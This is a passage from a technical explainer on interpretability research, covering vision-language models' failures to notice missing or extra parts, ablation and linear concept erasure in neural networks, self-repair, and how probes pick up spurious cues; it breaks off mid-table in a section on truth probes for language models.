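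The simulated message also came with a low confidence score. The researchers meant this to show that the detector had found nothing, but a model could take it to mean that the detector's result was uncertain. They also added the message only to questions about edited pictures, where a model could improve just by relying on the detector more often. The improvements therefore don't show whether the models became better at telling present parts from absent ones.

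Three of the models could also crop pictures and adjust their brightness and contrast before answering. This raised scores by less than five percentage points, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did not improve at all. In one case, a model cropped the picture so that an airplane's missing horizontal stabiliser was obvious, but then attributed its absence to the crop.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.2 reported that a part was missing in 65% of edited pictures with no reasoning, 66% with a little and 58% at the highest setting. With so few pictures, the decline isn't statistically significant.

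Guo and colleagues present the collection as evidence that the problem exists, not as a ranking of models or an estimate of how common it is. They chose the pictures by hand, and each picture changes a model's score by almost a percentage point. Sampling error alone is about nine points either way for a score of 58%, so the test can distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not most of the models that scored between them.

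### Counting an extra leg

If a model reports four legs because dogs have four, it should do so whether the dog in the picture has three legs or five, so adding a leg can test for this as well as removing one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 kinds of animal, and people selected pictures in which the extra leg was clear. The researchers then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs the animal had. They also altered logos, flags and game boards, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe.

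All five models had correctly identified and counted everything in a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy in counting legs was 2.12%.

| Altered picture | Average accuracy in counting |
|---|---|
| Birds with three legs | 1.0% |
| Mammals with five legs | 2.5% |
| Car logos | 0.4% |
| Shoe logos | 17.6% |
| Flags, number of stars | 11.8% |
| Flags, number of stripes | 4.5% |
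| Starting positions in chess and xiangqi with one piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |

The flags had one star or stripe added or removed. Those with one removed directly test the effect of a missing element, as do the incomplete chess positions. The models were right only 25% of the time when asked whether a five-legged animal had four legs, or the equivalent question for the other subjects. Telling them to double-check their answers or rely only on the picture improved accuracy slightly.

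Vo and colleagues found that 76% of answers across all their tasks, which also included optical illusions and patterned grids, matched the answer they had predicted from common knowledge. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the original and edited versions of pictures from the same collection. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of 197 original pictures, and it gave the same number for the edited versions of 131 of those 138.

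*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on another set of altered pictures. On counting questions, GPT-5 gave the correct answer 15.1% of the time, the usual answer 84.5% of the time and some other answer 0.4% of the time. It did better on questions about whether something was present, answering 57.7% correctly and giving the usual answer to 36.5%.

These figures suggest that the models relied on prior knowledge, but poor perception could produce many of the same answers. If two legs of a five-legged dog overlap, a model that mistakes them for one will count four, which is also the usual number. Removing a part separates the explanations better, because a model that only overlooks parts should report too few, rather than report one that has been removed. Even then, a model might mistake something else for the missing part, as OWLv2 did at a more sensitive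 setting when it identified the bubbler hole of a drinking fountain as the drain holes that the researchers had erased.

### Separating expectation from perception

To test whether vision-language models represent the extra leg internally, Vo and colleagues fitted linear probes to the image-processing part of such models. The probes identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Fitting them requires access to a model's activations, so the result doesn't apply directly to the five commercial models in the main test. A probe might also respond to traces of the editing. Still, the result suggests that information about the extra leg can reach a model without affecting its answer.

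Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, looked for the cause of such errors by giving models worked examples. In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, for instance, the researchers might show a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct count. They reasoned that a few examples are unlikely to teach a model to see legs, so if the examples correct its answer, it could probably count the legs already but was relying on how many the animal usually has.

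Researchers tested whether examples do more than teach a model the format of a task. They used five tasks, including leg counting and the colours of animals, with ordinary pictures and pictures that contradicted the usual answer. The examples covered the possible answers as evenly as possible, so that none was favoured. If the examples taught only the format, they should have helped equally with both kinds of picture. But with 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27 percentage points on the contradictory pictures and only 3 on the ordinary ones.

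In leg counting, the same model gained 29 points on altered animals and lost 6 on ordinary ones. The second-largest version gained 33 and lost 7. Five families of models with around 30 billion parameters all improved by 10 to 30 points over the tasks as a whole. Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less.

The losses on ordinary animals make sense if the answer combines an expectation with evidence from the picture. The numbers in this example are invented log-odds, as in the bird classifier of the first section, so positive values favour "two legs" and negative values favour "three legs". Before the examples, the model's expectation that a peacock has two legs contributes +4. Examples with unusual numbers of legs reduce this to +1.

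| Picture of a peacock | Evidence from the picture | Total before the examples | Total after the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three legs, which the model detects well | −3 | +1: "two", wrong | −2: "three", right |
| Three legs, which the model can't make out | 0 | +4: "two", wrong | +1: "two", wrong |
| Two legs and a feather that looks like a third | −2 | +2: "two", right | −1: "three", wrong |

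In the first row, the examples correct the answer without improving what the model sees. In the second, perception is too weak for the examples to help. In the third, the model does worse with a weaker expectation, because the expectation had kept a misleading detail from changing its answer. Expectation and weak perception can therefore both be part of the explanation, since an expectation matters most when the picture provides weak evidence.

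Wang and colleagues also found signs of weak perception. The examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. In a test with 8 to 16 simple shapes, where knowledge of animals could not interfere, the examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others, such as 10 and 15. The examples seem to help a model use an ability it already has, but they don't reliably improve a weak one.

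Vo and colleagues had also tried giving models examples, such as pumas with five legs, but found that they didn't help. Some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and sets of examples. Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary and altered animals and gave up to 32 examples, which may have made the purpose of the task clearer, but neither study shows why their results differ.

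### When recognising the animal causes the error

The examples might have changed the models' answers in several ways, so Wang and colleagues also intervened inside the network. A vision-language model converts a picture into a list of tokens, each a set of activations that represents part of the picture. The researchers estimated which words the tokens' activations corresponded to. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, some tokens corresponded to "peacock" and others to its legs. With examples, the models gave less weight to the "peacock" tokens and more to the leg tokens when producing an answer.

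Instead of giving examples, the researchers then blocked the "peacock" tokens while the model produced its answer. On the mixed set of ordinary and altered animals, this raised counting accuracy from 41% to 59% for Google's Gemma-4 31B and by 14 percentage points for a Qwen3-VL model. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Recognising the animal therefore seems to cause some of the counting errors by leading the model towards the animal's usual number of legs.

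Two other results support this. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by two to six points. Removing the background raised average accuracy across all their tasks from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers by more than half. They conclude that the background encourages the model to give the usual answer. But removing it also makes an animal's legs easier to see, so better perception could explain part of the improvement.

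Recognising a familiar object can make it harder for a vision-language model to notice that a part is missing. A model that correctly identifies a three-legged dog as a dog can still answer "four" when asked how many legs it has, because dogs usually have four.

### Too few pictures of incomplete objects

Guo and colleagues also suggest that models fail because their training data contain few pictures of objects with parts missing. This could strengthen a model's expectation that the usual parts are present, for example if almost every airplane it was trained on had engines. It could also weaken perception, because the model has few examples from which to learn the difference between a missing part and one that is hidden or outside the frame.

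Performance also drops on pictures that are unusual in other ways. Lin and colleagues tested models on generated scenes that defy common sense, such as a cat towering over buildings. They asked six questions about each picture and based the score on the worst of the six answers. GPT-4.1 scored 86% on ordinary scenes and 60% on the strange ones, on which people scored 96%. Some of the errors in the other experiments could therefore be due to the pictures being unfamiliar rather than to the missing parts specifically.

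The blocking experiment suggests that a shortage of training pictures can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose without additional training examples of altered animals. Adding some pictures of objects with missing parts to the training data isn't enough either. NegAwareQwen, a model trained on easier pictures of this kind, reported that a part was missing in only about 42% of Guo and colleagues' edited pictures. Its poor result may come from its size or from the narrow range of its training pictures, so a larger and more varied set might still work.

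Vo and colleagues found that in two model families, larger versions tended to do worse on the altered pictures. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36%, about twice the score of the five general models. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, so the error rates may not apply to later systems.

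## Deleting units and directions inside the network

When Wang and colleagues blocked the "peacock" tokens, they changed how the network processed the picture but left the picture itself intact. This is called ablation, in which researchers delete or neutralise part of a network and run the rest as before. They don't have to paint anything out of the picture or fill a gap, and they can also target features that have no particular place in a picture, such as a bird's ability to fly, provided the network represents them.

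An ablation, like a change to the picture, may make the network's own readout fail even though a newly fitted readout could still recognise the category. Most of the experiments below measured only the network's own output.

### Deleting single units

Some units in image classifiers respond only to pictures of one category, and researchers nicknamed them "cat neurons". *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes DeepMind experiments that compared these units with confusing ones, which respond to a seemingly random mixture of things. When the researchers deleted units, they found little relationship between how selective a unit was and how much less accurately the network labelled pictures without it. Networks that classified new pictures well also withstood the deletion of large groups of units better than networks that had only memorised their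 training pictures.

However, overall accuracy can barely change when a network loses the ability to recognise one category. With 1,000 equally common categories, deleting a unit that made the network fail on every cat but affected no other category would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked at each category separately. They trained a small network to 94.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, then deleted the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. The table shows the results for four of these units. These figures also come from the network's own labels.

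| Deleted unit | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gained 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 | 1 lost far more than any other digit |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 looks like a detector for the digit 1, but deleting unit 12 also made the network fail on most 1s, so neither unit could compensate for the loss of the other. Deleting two units together usually did more damage than the two separate deletions combined. Meyes and colleagues took this as a sign of redundancy, where one unit can compensate for the loss of another, but a threshold can produce the same pattern without redundancy. For example, a digit might need a score of 2 to be recognised and have a score of 5, with two unrelated units contributing 2 each. Deleting either unit leaves 3, which is enough, but deleting both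 leaves 1, which is too low. Researchers would have to look at the scores as well as the labels to distinguish the two explanations.

A second study from the same group measured labels and representations separately. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters and disabled half of the units in its first layer. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for one class but only 0.4 for another. The researchers then drew a two-dimensional map of each layer's activations and counted how many of each picture's six nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. Disabling the units hardly changed this count, except in the output layer.

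So the inner layers may still have separated the classes even when the network's own readout confused them. The evidence is only suggestive, because a count averaged over ten classes could hide damage to one of them, and a two-dimensional map loses much of the detail in a layer with hundreds or thousands of activations. Fitting a new readout to each damaged layer would have tested the idea more directly.

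In a 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, and then retrained it briefly. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even after repeated deletions had removed up to 80% of one layer's filters. But the network could have learned new features during retraining, so the recovery doesn't show that the surviving filters already carried enough information to recognise the categories.

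### From units to directions

A network often spreads a feature over many units, and then no single deletion removes it. Researchers can instead delete a direction in activation space. Let x be a list of activations and f a direction of length one that represents some feature, such as flight. The dot product x·f, the weighted sum from the first section, measures how far x lies along f. Subtracting that much of f gives

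x′ = x − (x·f)f.

The new point, x′ = x − (x·f)f, has no component along f, because f·f = 1 and so x′·f = x·f − x·f = 0. Its score along any direction g at right angles to f is the same as before, because f·g = 0 and so x′·g = x·g. Mathematicians call this the projection of x onto the orthogonal complement of f.

The method assumes that the feature lies along one direction, which is true of only some features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds. For example, several language models represent the sentiment of film reviews as a direction, but some arrange the days of the week in a circle. Deleting one direction in the plane of the circle flattens it onto a line, but for most choices of direction the seven days still occupy seven different points.

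Researchers also have to choose the feature that the network uses. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Erasing the black-and-white direction would probably have left most of the network's knowledge of the board intact.

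### One erased feature and two readouts

The following numbers are invented. Let c be a network's direction for "bird" and f its direction for flight, both of length one. Most birds fly, so the two directions overlap, with a cosine (their dot product) of 0.6. The network classifies an animal as a bird if its score on c is at least 2. A sparrow with activation 3c scores 3.

The sparrow's component along f is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so erasing flight leaves 3c − 1.8f. The score on c is now 3 − 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.92, and the network no longer classifies the sparrow as a bird.

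Much of what distinguished the sparrow is still there. The remaining activation has a length of √(3² − 1.8²) = 2.4 and points in the direction (c − 0.6f)/0.8. A readout refitted to this direction gives the sparrow a score of 2.4, which passes the same threshold. The network's own readout can't use this remaining information because it is fixed and still measures along c, including the part along f that no longer carries any activation.

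In general, the fixed readout keeps a fraction 1 − cos² of its score, and the refitted readout keeps the square root of that fraction.

| Cosine between "bird" and flight | Score on the fixed readout | Score on a refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The category is gone only in the last row. With a cosine of 0.9, a refitted readout could still work if other animals score near zero and the activations aren't too noisy.

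The result also depends on the example. A bird with the activation 4c would still score 2.56 on the fixed readout after flight is erased, and would still be classified as a bird. An experimenter who tested only clear cases like this would wrongly conclude that flight didn't matter. A bat with the activation 3.5f, which is all flight, originally scores 2.1 and is misclassified as a bird. Erasing flight lowers its score to 0, which corrects the error. One ablation can therefore make the readout reject both some true members of a category and some non-members it had wrongly accepted.

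### What linear erasure guarantees

The example assumed that f was known. In practice researchers have to estimate it, and if they miss some of the feature, a second probe may find the part they missed. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), give an exact condition for avoiding this. Linear predictors can extract no information about a concept from a representation if, and only if, the average activation is the same in every group that the concept defines, here fliers and non-fliers.

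If fliers and non-fliers have the same average activation, every linear score also has the same average in both groups, because a linear score of an average equals the average of the scores. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training, a varying score can't do better than a constant one with the same average. The best linear predictor therefore gives the same output whatever the activations are.

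LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets this condition while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by the average squared change. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated (whitening), P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, P covers at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the simple projection derived above is the special case in which the activations already have an average of zero and need no rescaling.

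The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear readouts. Suppose that along some direction every non-flier has the value 0, while a quarter of the fliers have −3 and the rest have 1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves this direction unchanged. Yet the absolute value separates the groups perfectly, and two ReLU units can compute it. The network's later layers could still use information about flight after a perfect linear erasure.

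If the groups are equally large, even a simple cutoff works well here, since calling everything above 0.5 a flier is right 87.5% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error rate is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that a linear score can rank fliers above non-fliers more often than not even when the groups' averages are equal.

Erasure can also remove too much. In the invented world of the first section, 47% of flying things are birds, compared with 2% of things that don't fly. A network in that world might have a single activation, 1 for birds and 0 for everything else, and not represent flight. The activation would still average 0.47 for things that fly and 0.02 for things that don't, so erasing flight would erase the whole activation. The network could then no longer recognise birds, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that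 it had recognised them by their flight.

This matters for any typical feature, since such features are by definition correlated with their category. A variant called SPLINCE erases a concept while keeping the activations' correlation with the category label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers a constraint that applies separately within each group of the task. Here, that would mean comparing flying birds with flightless birds, and non-birds that fly with non-birds that don't. In the single-activation network, birds have the same value whether or not they fly, so this constraint would leave the activation unchanged.

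### Erasing a property and measuring behaviour

LEACE's theorem concerns what a representation contains, but testing whether the network uses that information requires looking at its behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They erased properties such as a word's part of speech from BERT's activations and checked whether it then became worse at predicting words.

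They used a method that predates LEACE. They fitted a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what was left until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's own word-prediction layer.

BERT represents each word with 768 activations, which gives 768 independent directions, and removing some properties meant removing most of them. Removing that many directions would probably harm the predictions whatever they encoded, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

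| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing the property | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject or object) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as person or place) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
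| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop for any property, but this is weak evidence that the network relies on them, because removing 738 random directions as a control lowered it by 82. In a second version of the experiment, with the words masked, both removals left accuracy at 4.7%, because removing so many directions had wiped out all the information. The evidence is much better for part of speech, where the erasure lowered accuracy far more than the control did.

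The last two rows show the opposite case. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing this information did not harm word prediction. That layer contained the information, but the word-prediction layer didn't depend on it. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property would harm word prediction.

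Elazar and colleagues added a second control to test whether the erasure had removed anything besides the property. They gave BERT each word's correct property value as extra input and retrained the final layer. Accuracy rose to 93% for the detailed parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information. The table's results come from the original final layer, not a retrained one.

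Much of this unintended damage comes from the repeated projections. Whether a phrase starts at a given word has only two possible values, so LEACE would have to remove only one direction, while Elazar and colleagues removed 36. For the 41 grammatical relations, LEACE would have to remove at most 40 directions instead of the 738 they removed.

### Why a harmless deletion proves little

If deleting a flight direction does not affect "bird", the network may not have used flight, or another part of the network may have made up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, describes this kind of self-repair in language models.

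The paper explains it with a toy model. An input u passes through a component x, which copies it, so x = u. A later component f adds its own contribution, which gives the output

y = x + f(x, u).

In the self-repair case, the later component's output f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. The intact network therefore outputs x + f = u + 0 = u. If researchers set x to 0, f becomes u and the network outputs 0 + u = u. The deletion doesn't change the output, even though x produced all of it beforehand.

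The same null result also occurs if f always equals −x, because f then cancels x and the output is 0 with or without the deletion. In this case, x really does make no net contribution to the output. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to record the later component, f, as well as the output. The deletion raises f from 0 to u in the first case and from −u to 0 in the second. According to McGrath and colleagues, these simple circuits describe real language models surprisingly well. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continue this line of research.

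A self-repairing component may contribute nothing to the score until another part of the network is deleted, so researchers who rank components by their contribution in the intact network would overlook it. Self-repair differs in this way from the redundancy in the training data discussed earlier. When feathers and beaks both indicate a bird, the intact network may already use both.

The earlier a feature is erased, the more layers remain that could recover it, for instance from other words in the sentence. This is less of a concern for the null results in amnesic probing, because Elazar and colleagues passed the altered activations straight to the last layer, which left no later layers to recover the feature. To prevent such recovery, Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn.

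### What to put in place of a deleted activation

A deletion that harms performance can also mislead, because the deleted activation has to be replaced with some value. Zero is the obvious choice, but the unit may never have that value. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs, and resampled ablation uses its value on another input chosen at random.

In this invented example, birds and other animals are equally common. One unit has the value 6 for birds and 4 for other animals. A second unit has the value 1.5 for birds and 0 for other animals. The network adds the two values and answers "bird" if the total is above 5.75, which classifies every animal correctly. Researchers then ablate the first unit.

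| Replacement for the first unit | Total for birds | Total for other animals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 7.5 | 4 | 100% |
| Zero | 1.5 | 0 | 50%: calls nothing a bird |
| Mean (5) | 6.5 | 5 | 100% |
| Resampled (6 or 4) | 7.5 or 5.5 | 6 or 4 | 50%: wrong on half of each group |

Zero ablation makes the first unit look indispensable because it removes mainly the constant part of the unit's activation, which the threshold depends on. Mean ablation keeps this part and removes only the difference between birds and other animals, and the second unit is then enough to recognise a bird. Resampling uses only values that the unit actually takes, but half of the time it gives a bird the value of another animal, which is evidence against "bird". It is therefore closer to indicating that the feature is absent than to hiding whether it is present.

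The choice of replacement affects the result only because the network's own readout is fixed. A refitted readout would reach 100% in all three cases by using the second unit alone.

None of the three replacements is always best. The mean of 5 never occurs in this example, and a later unit might respond to it unpredictably. Resampled values are individually realistic but may form unrealistic combinations, such as a beak unit's value from a bird with a scale unit's value from a trout. Zero is a reasonable choice for a ReLU unit that is usually inactive. Meyes and colleagues used zero throughout, so some of the accuracy losses in their studies may come from the missing constant part.

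### Projecting out directions in robot controllers

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) applied these methods to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They found that linear probes could predict the robot's next movement from the activations, explaining 97% to 98% of its variation. When they projected out the probes' directions, this figure necessarily fell to about zero, and the robots failed at their tasks. They conclude that the networks rely on the information in these directions.

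This tests the networks' own behaviour, not only what a probe can detect. But Grant and colleagues report the result without a failure rate or a comparison with random projections. That comparison matters because a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to what a direction represents, as another of their experiments shows. When they replaced the activations of two layers in one model with random vectors of the same length, the success rate fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another, although this is a more drastic change than projecting out a few directions.

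They also took the 20 activations, out of 1,024 in one layer, that best distinguished between tasks, and replaced them with values recorded during a different task. In three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed the original task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time. The layer contained information about the task, but the robot's behaviour mostly didn't depend on those 20 activations. As with other null results, the remaining 1,004 may have held the same information. Grant and colleagues suggest that redundancy explains why deleting one sparse autoencoder latent often had no effect either.

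Their best-controlled test added a direction instead of removing one. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, so the robot rarely did the chosen task, then added a single direction for that task to an early layer.

| Input to the robot controller π0.5 | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler words | 12 of 150 |
| Filler words and the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
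| Filler words and a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler words and another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

The two controls rule out the size of the disturbance alone as the explanation. The result shows that the direction is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, but not that it is necessary. The result also depends on the layer and the network, since edits at two later layers failed in a pilot and edits of this kind had no effect on one of the other four models.

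### Fixing a concept's location during training

All these methods look for a concept after training, when the network may already have mixed it with others. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead chose where to put the concept before training. They trained small networks to compress a colour into a vector z of four or five numbers, scaled to length one, and then reconstruct the colour from z. For a few examples labelled "red", they added a penalty of 1 − z·v, where v is the unit vector along the first axis, so the penalty is zero when z equals v. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough.

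Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression projects the red direction out of the activations while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write to or read from the first axis. The table shows the increase in reconstruction error (the average squared error over the red, green and blue values).

| Colour | Suppression, red anchored | Weight ablation, red anchored | Suppression, axis reserved for red | Weight ablation, axis reserved for red |
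|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected error is 0.25 if the network reconstructs red as medium grey, and 0.33 if it produces a random colour. The two methods differ in this way because suppression shortens z, which takes it outside the range the decoder learned to handle, while the network rescales z to length one after a weight ablation.

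In the first version, weight ablation destroyed cyan along with red. Training had not kept other colours off the axis used for red, and the network had probably represented cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end. In the second version, training also pushed all colours away from the axis early on and let red return later. Weight ablation then removed red and left cyan intact.

After suppression, the error for each colour grew with the square of its cosine with red, so orange lost some accuracy and red lost much more. The same squared relationship appears in the sparrow example, where a cosine of 0.6 lowered the fixed readout's score by 36%.

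These errors measure what the network's own decoder could do with the remaining numbers, and a newly trained decoder might still find red in them. Fraser and Wielopolski also chose each network from 60 training runs, partly for how selectively the removal worked. On their measure of selectivity, where 1 is perfect, weight ablation scored 0.98 in the chosen network but averaged 0.86 over the runs, with wide variation. They removed a whole category rather than one of its typical features. To test whether a network needs flight to recognise birds, researchers could anchor flight to its own axis and delete that axis.

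So far the method has worked only in these small networks, where everything the decoder receives must pass through four or five numbers. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a blog post about the work, calls transformers the most pressing next step. In a transformer, information can bypass an anchored layer through residual connections, which carry activations past a layer's computations, or later layers can retrieve it from other tokens. It is an open question whether a concept removed from its reserved place would stay removed.

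## Whether probes and sparse autoencoders separate a concept from its usual cues

Fraser and Wielopolski knew where to delete red from their networks because they had chosen where to put it. In an already trained network, researchers first have to find a direction for a concept such as red or flight. They can fit a probe to labelled examples, or train a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. Either method may return a direction that mixes the concept with things that usually accompany it. If a direction mixes horse with grass, deleting it would show only that the network relies on at least one of them.

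### How a probe picks up extra cues

A linear probe adds a constant b to a weighted sum of the activations z and turns this score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·z + b)),

where v is the list of weights. To find a direction for horses, researchers adjust v and b to minimise the loss

L = −(average of ln p over pictures with a horse) − (average of ln(1 − p) over pictures without one).

If v and b start at zero, p is 1/2 for every picture, and the first adjustment moves v along μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activations for horse pictures minus those for the other pictures. Any activation that is higher on average in horse pictures therefore gets a positive weight, whether it responds to horses or to grass. Later adjustments depend mostly on the pictures the probe still gets wrong. Pictures of horses on beaches and of pastures without horses can reduce the weight on grass, but only if the training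 set contains enough of them.

A probe can be highly accurate even if its direction mixes a concept with its usual cues. In an invented example, one activation is 1 if the picture shows a horse and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for grass. Grass appears in 90% of the horse pictures and 10% of the others, so the two groups' average activations differ by 1 for horse and 0.8 for grass. A probe with these differences as weights and a threshold of 0.9, halfway between the groups' average scores, classifies every picture correctly, including a horse on a beach (which scores 1) and an empty pasture (0.8). But projecting the probe's direction out of the empty pasture's activations lowers the grass activation from 1 to 0.61, even though there is no horse to remove.

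### A horse probe fitted without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much real probes rely on such cues. They trained probes on a late layer of a ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not for each probe. Every probe separated its training pictures perfectly, because the layer has far more activations than there were pictures. On new pictures, the probes' accuracy averaged 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

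For each object, the researchers then fitted a second probe using no pictures of it. For horses, they ran the first probe on pictures without horses, collected 50 that it labelled as horses, and fitted a new probe to tell these from other pictures without horses. On the original test, the second probes averaged 74%. Their directions also resembled those of the first probes, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often share a room.

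Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, but their result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They used the first probe to choose the second one's training pictures, so the second partly learned to copy the first, including whatever the first had learned about horses themselves. A cow in a field might set off a false alarm for a horse because of the field or because of its legs. The researchers call a predictive feature spurious if it is not causally necessary for the concept. This definition would cover even core features such as legs and a tiger's stripes.

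A more direct test replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that did not contain the object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call the accuracy on these pictures hard accuracy, and used it to compare five kinds of concept vector, meaning five ways to find a direction:

- **Classifier:** the probe described above.
- **Pattern:** the difference between the averages, μ⁺ − μ⁻.
- **Segmentation:** a direction fitted to predict which positions in the picture the object occupies.
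- **Mixed:** the average of the classifier and segmentation directions.
- **Joint:** a direction fitted to both tasks at once.

Each kind came in two versions, one that could weight the same feature differently at each position in the picture and one that weighted it equally everywhere. The table shows the equal-weight versions, which did better on both measures of accuracy.

| Concept vector | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of positive evidence located on the object |
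|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Pattern | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Segmentation | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Mixed | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Joint | 82.1% | 54.7% | 15.2% |

With new backgrounds, the accuracy of all five fell close to chance. The segmentation vector was the least accurate on the original pictures and the most accurate on the altered ones, so choosing a probe by its accuracy on the original pictures would have meant rejecting the one that depended least on the background. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the pasted pictures. Some objects also filled as little as 1% of the picture, which leaves little to recognise without the original background.

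The last column is useful mainly for comparing methods, because a probe that drew evidence evenly from the whole picture would get a score equal to the share of the picture the object covered. Maps of the evidence were more informative in individual cases. For example, some building probes drew evidence from the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

The researchers' remaining measure, augmentation robustness, is how stable the probe's score is when they change the picture but keep the object, for example by mirroring the picture or adding noise. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v has length one, the measure is 1 minus the average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖. All the vectors scored above 0.9, but a meaningless direction would also score close to 1, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

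The concept vectors do partly capture their concepts. Moving the activations along the dog direction raised the ResNet50's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and its scores for most other categories roughly half the time. An accurate probe therefore probably points partly towards the concept and partly towards its surroundings, but researchers can't work out the proportions from its accuracy.

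### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers who probe language models vary the form of a sentence, since it has no background to replace as an image does. To look for the concept of truth, for example, they record a model's activations for statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" and fit a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes fitted to affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Japan".

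Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements differ along two directions. One direction separates true from false in both plain and negated statements. The other also separates them, but its sign reverses in negated statements. The positions in this table are invented.

| Statement | Truth value | General truth direction | Direction that reverses | Score of a probe fitted to plain statements |
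|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | +1 | +1.5 | +3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −1 | −1.5 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | +1 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
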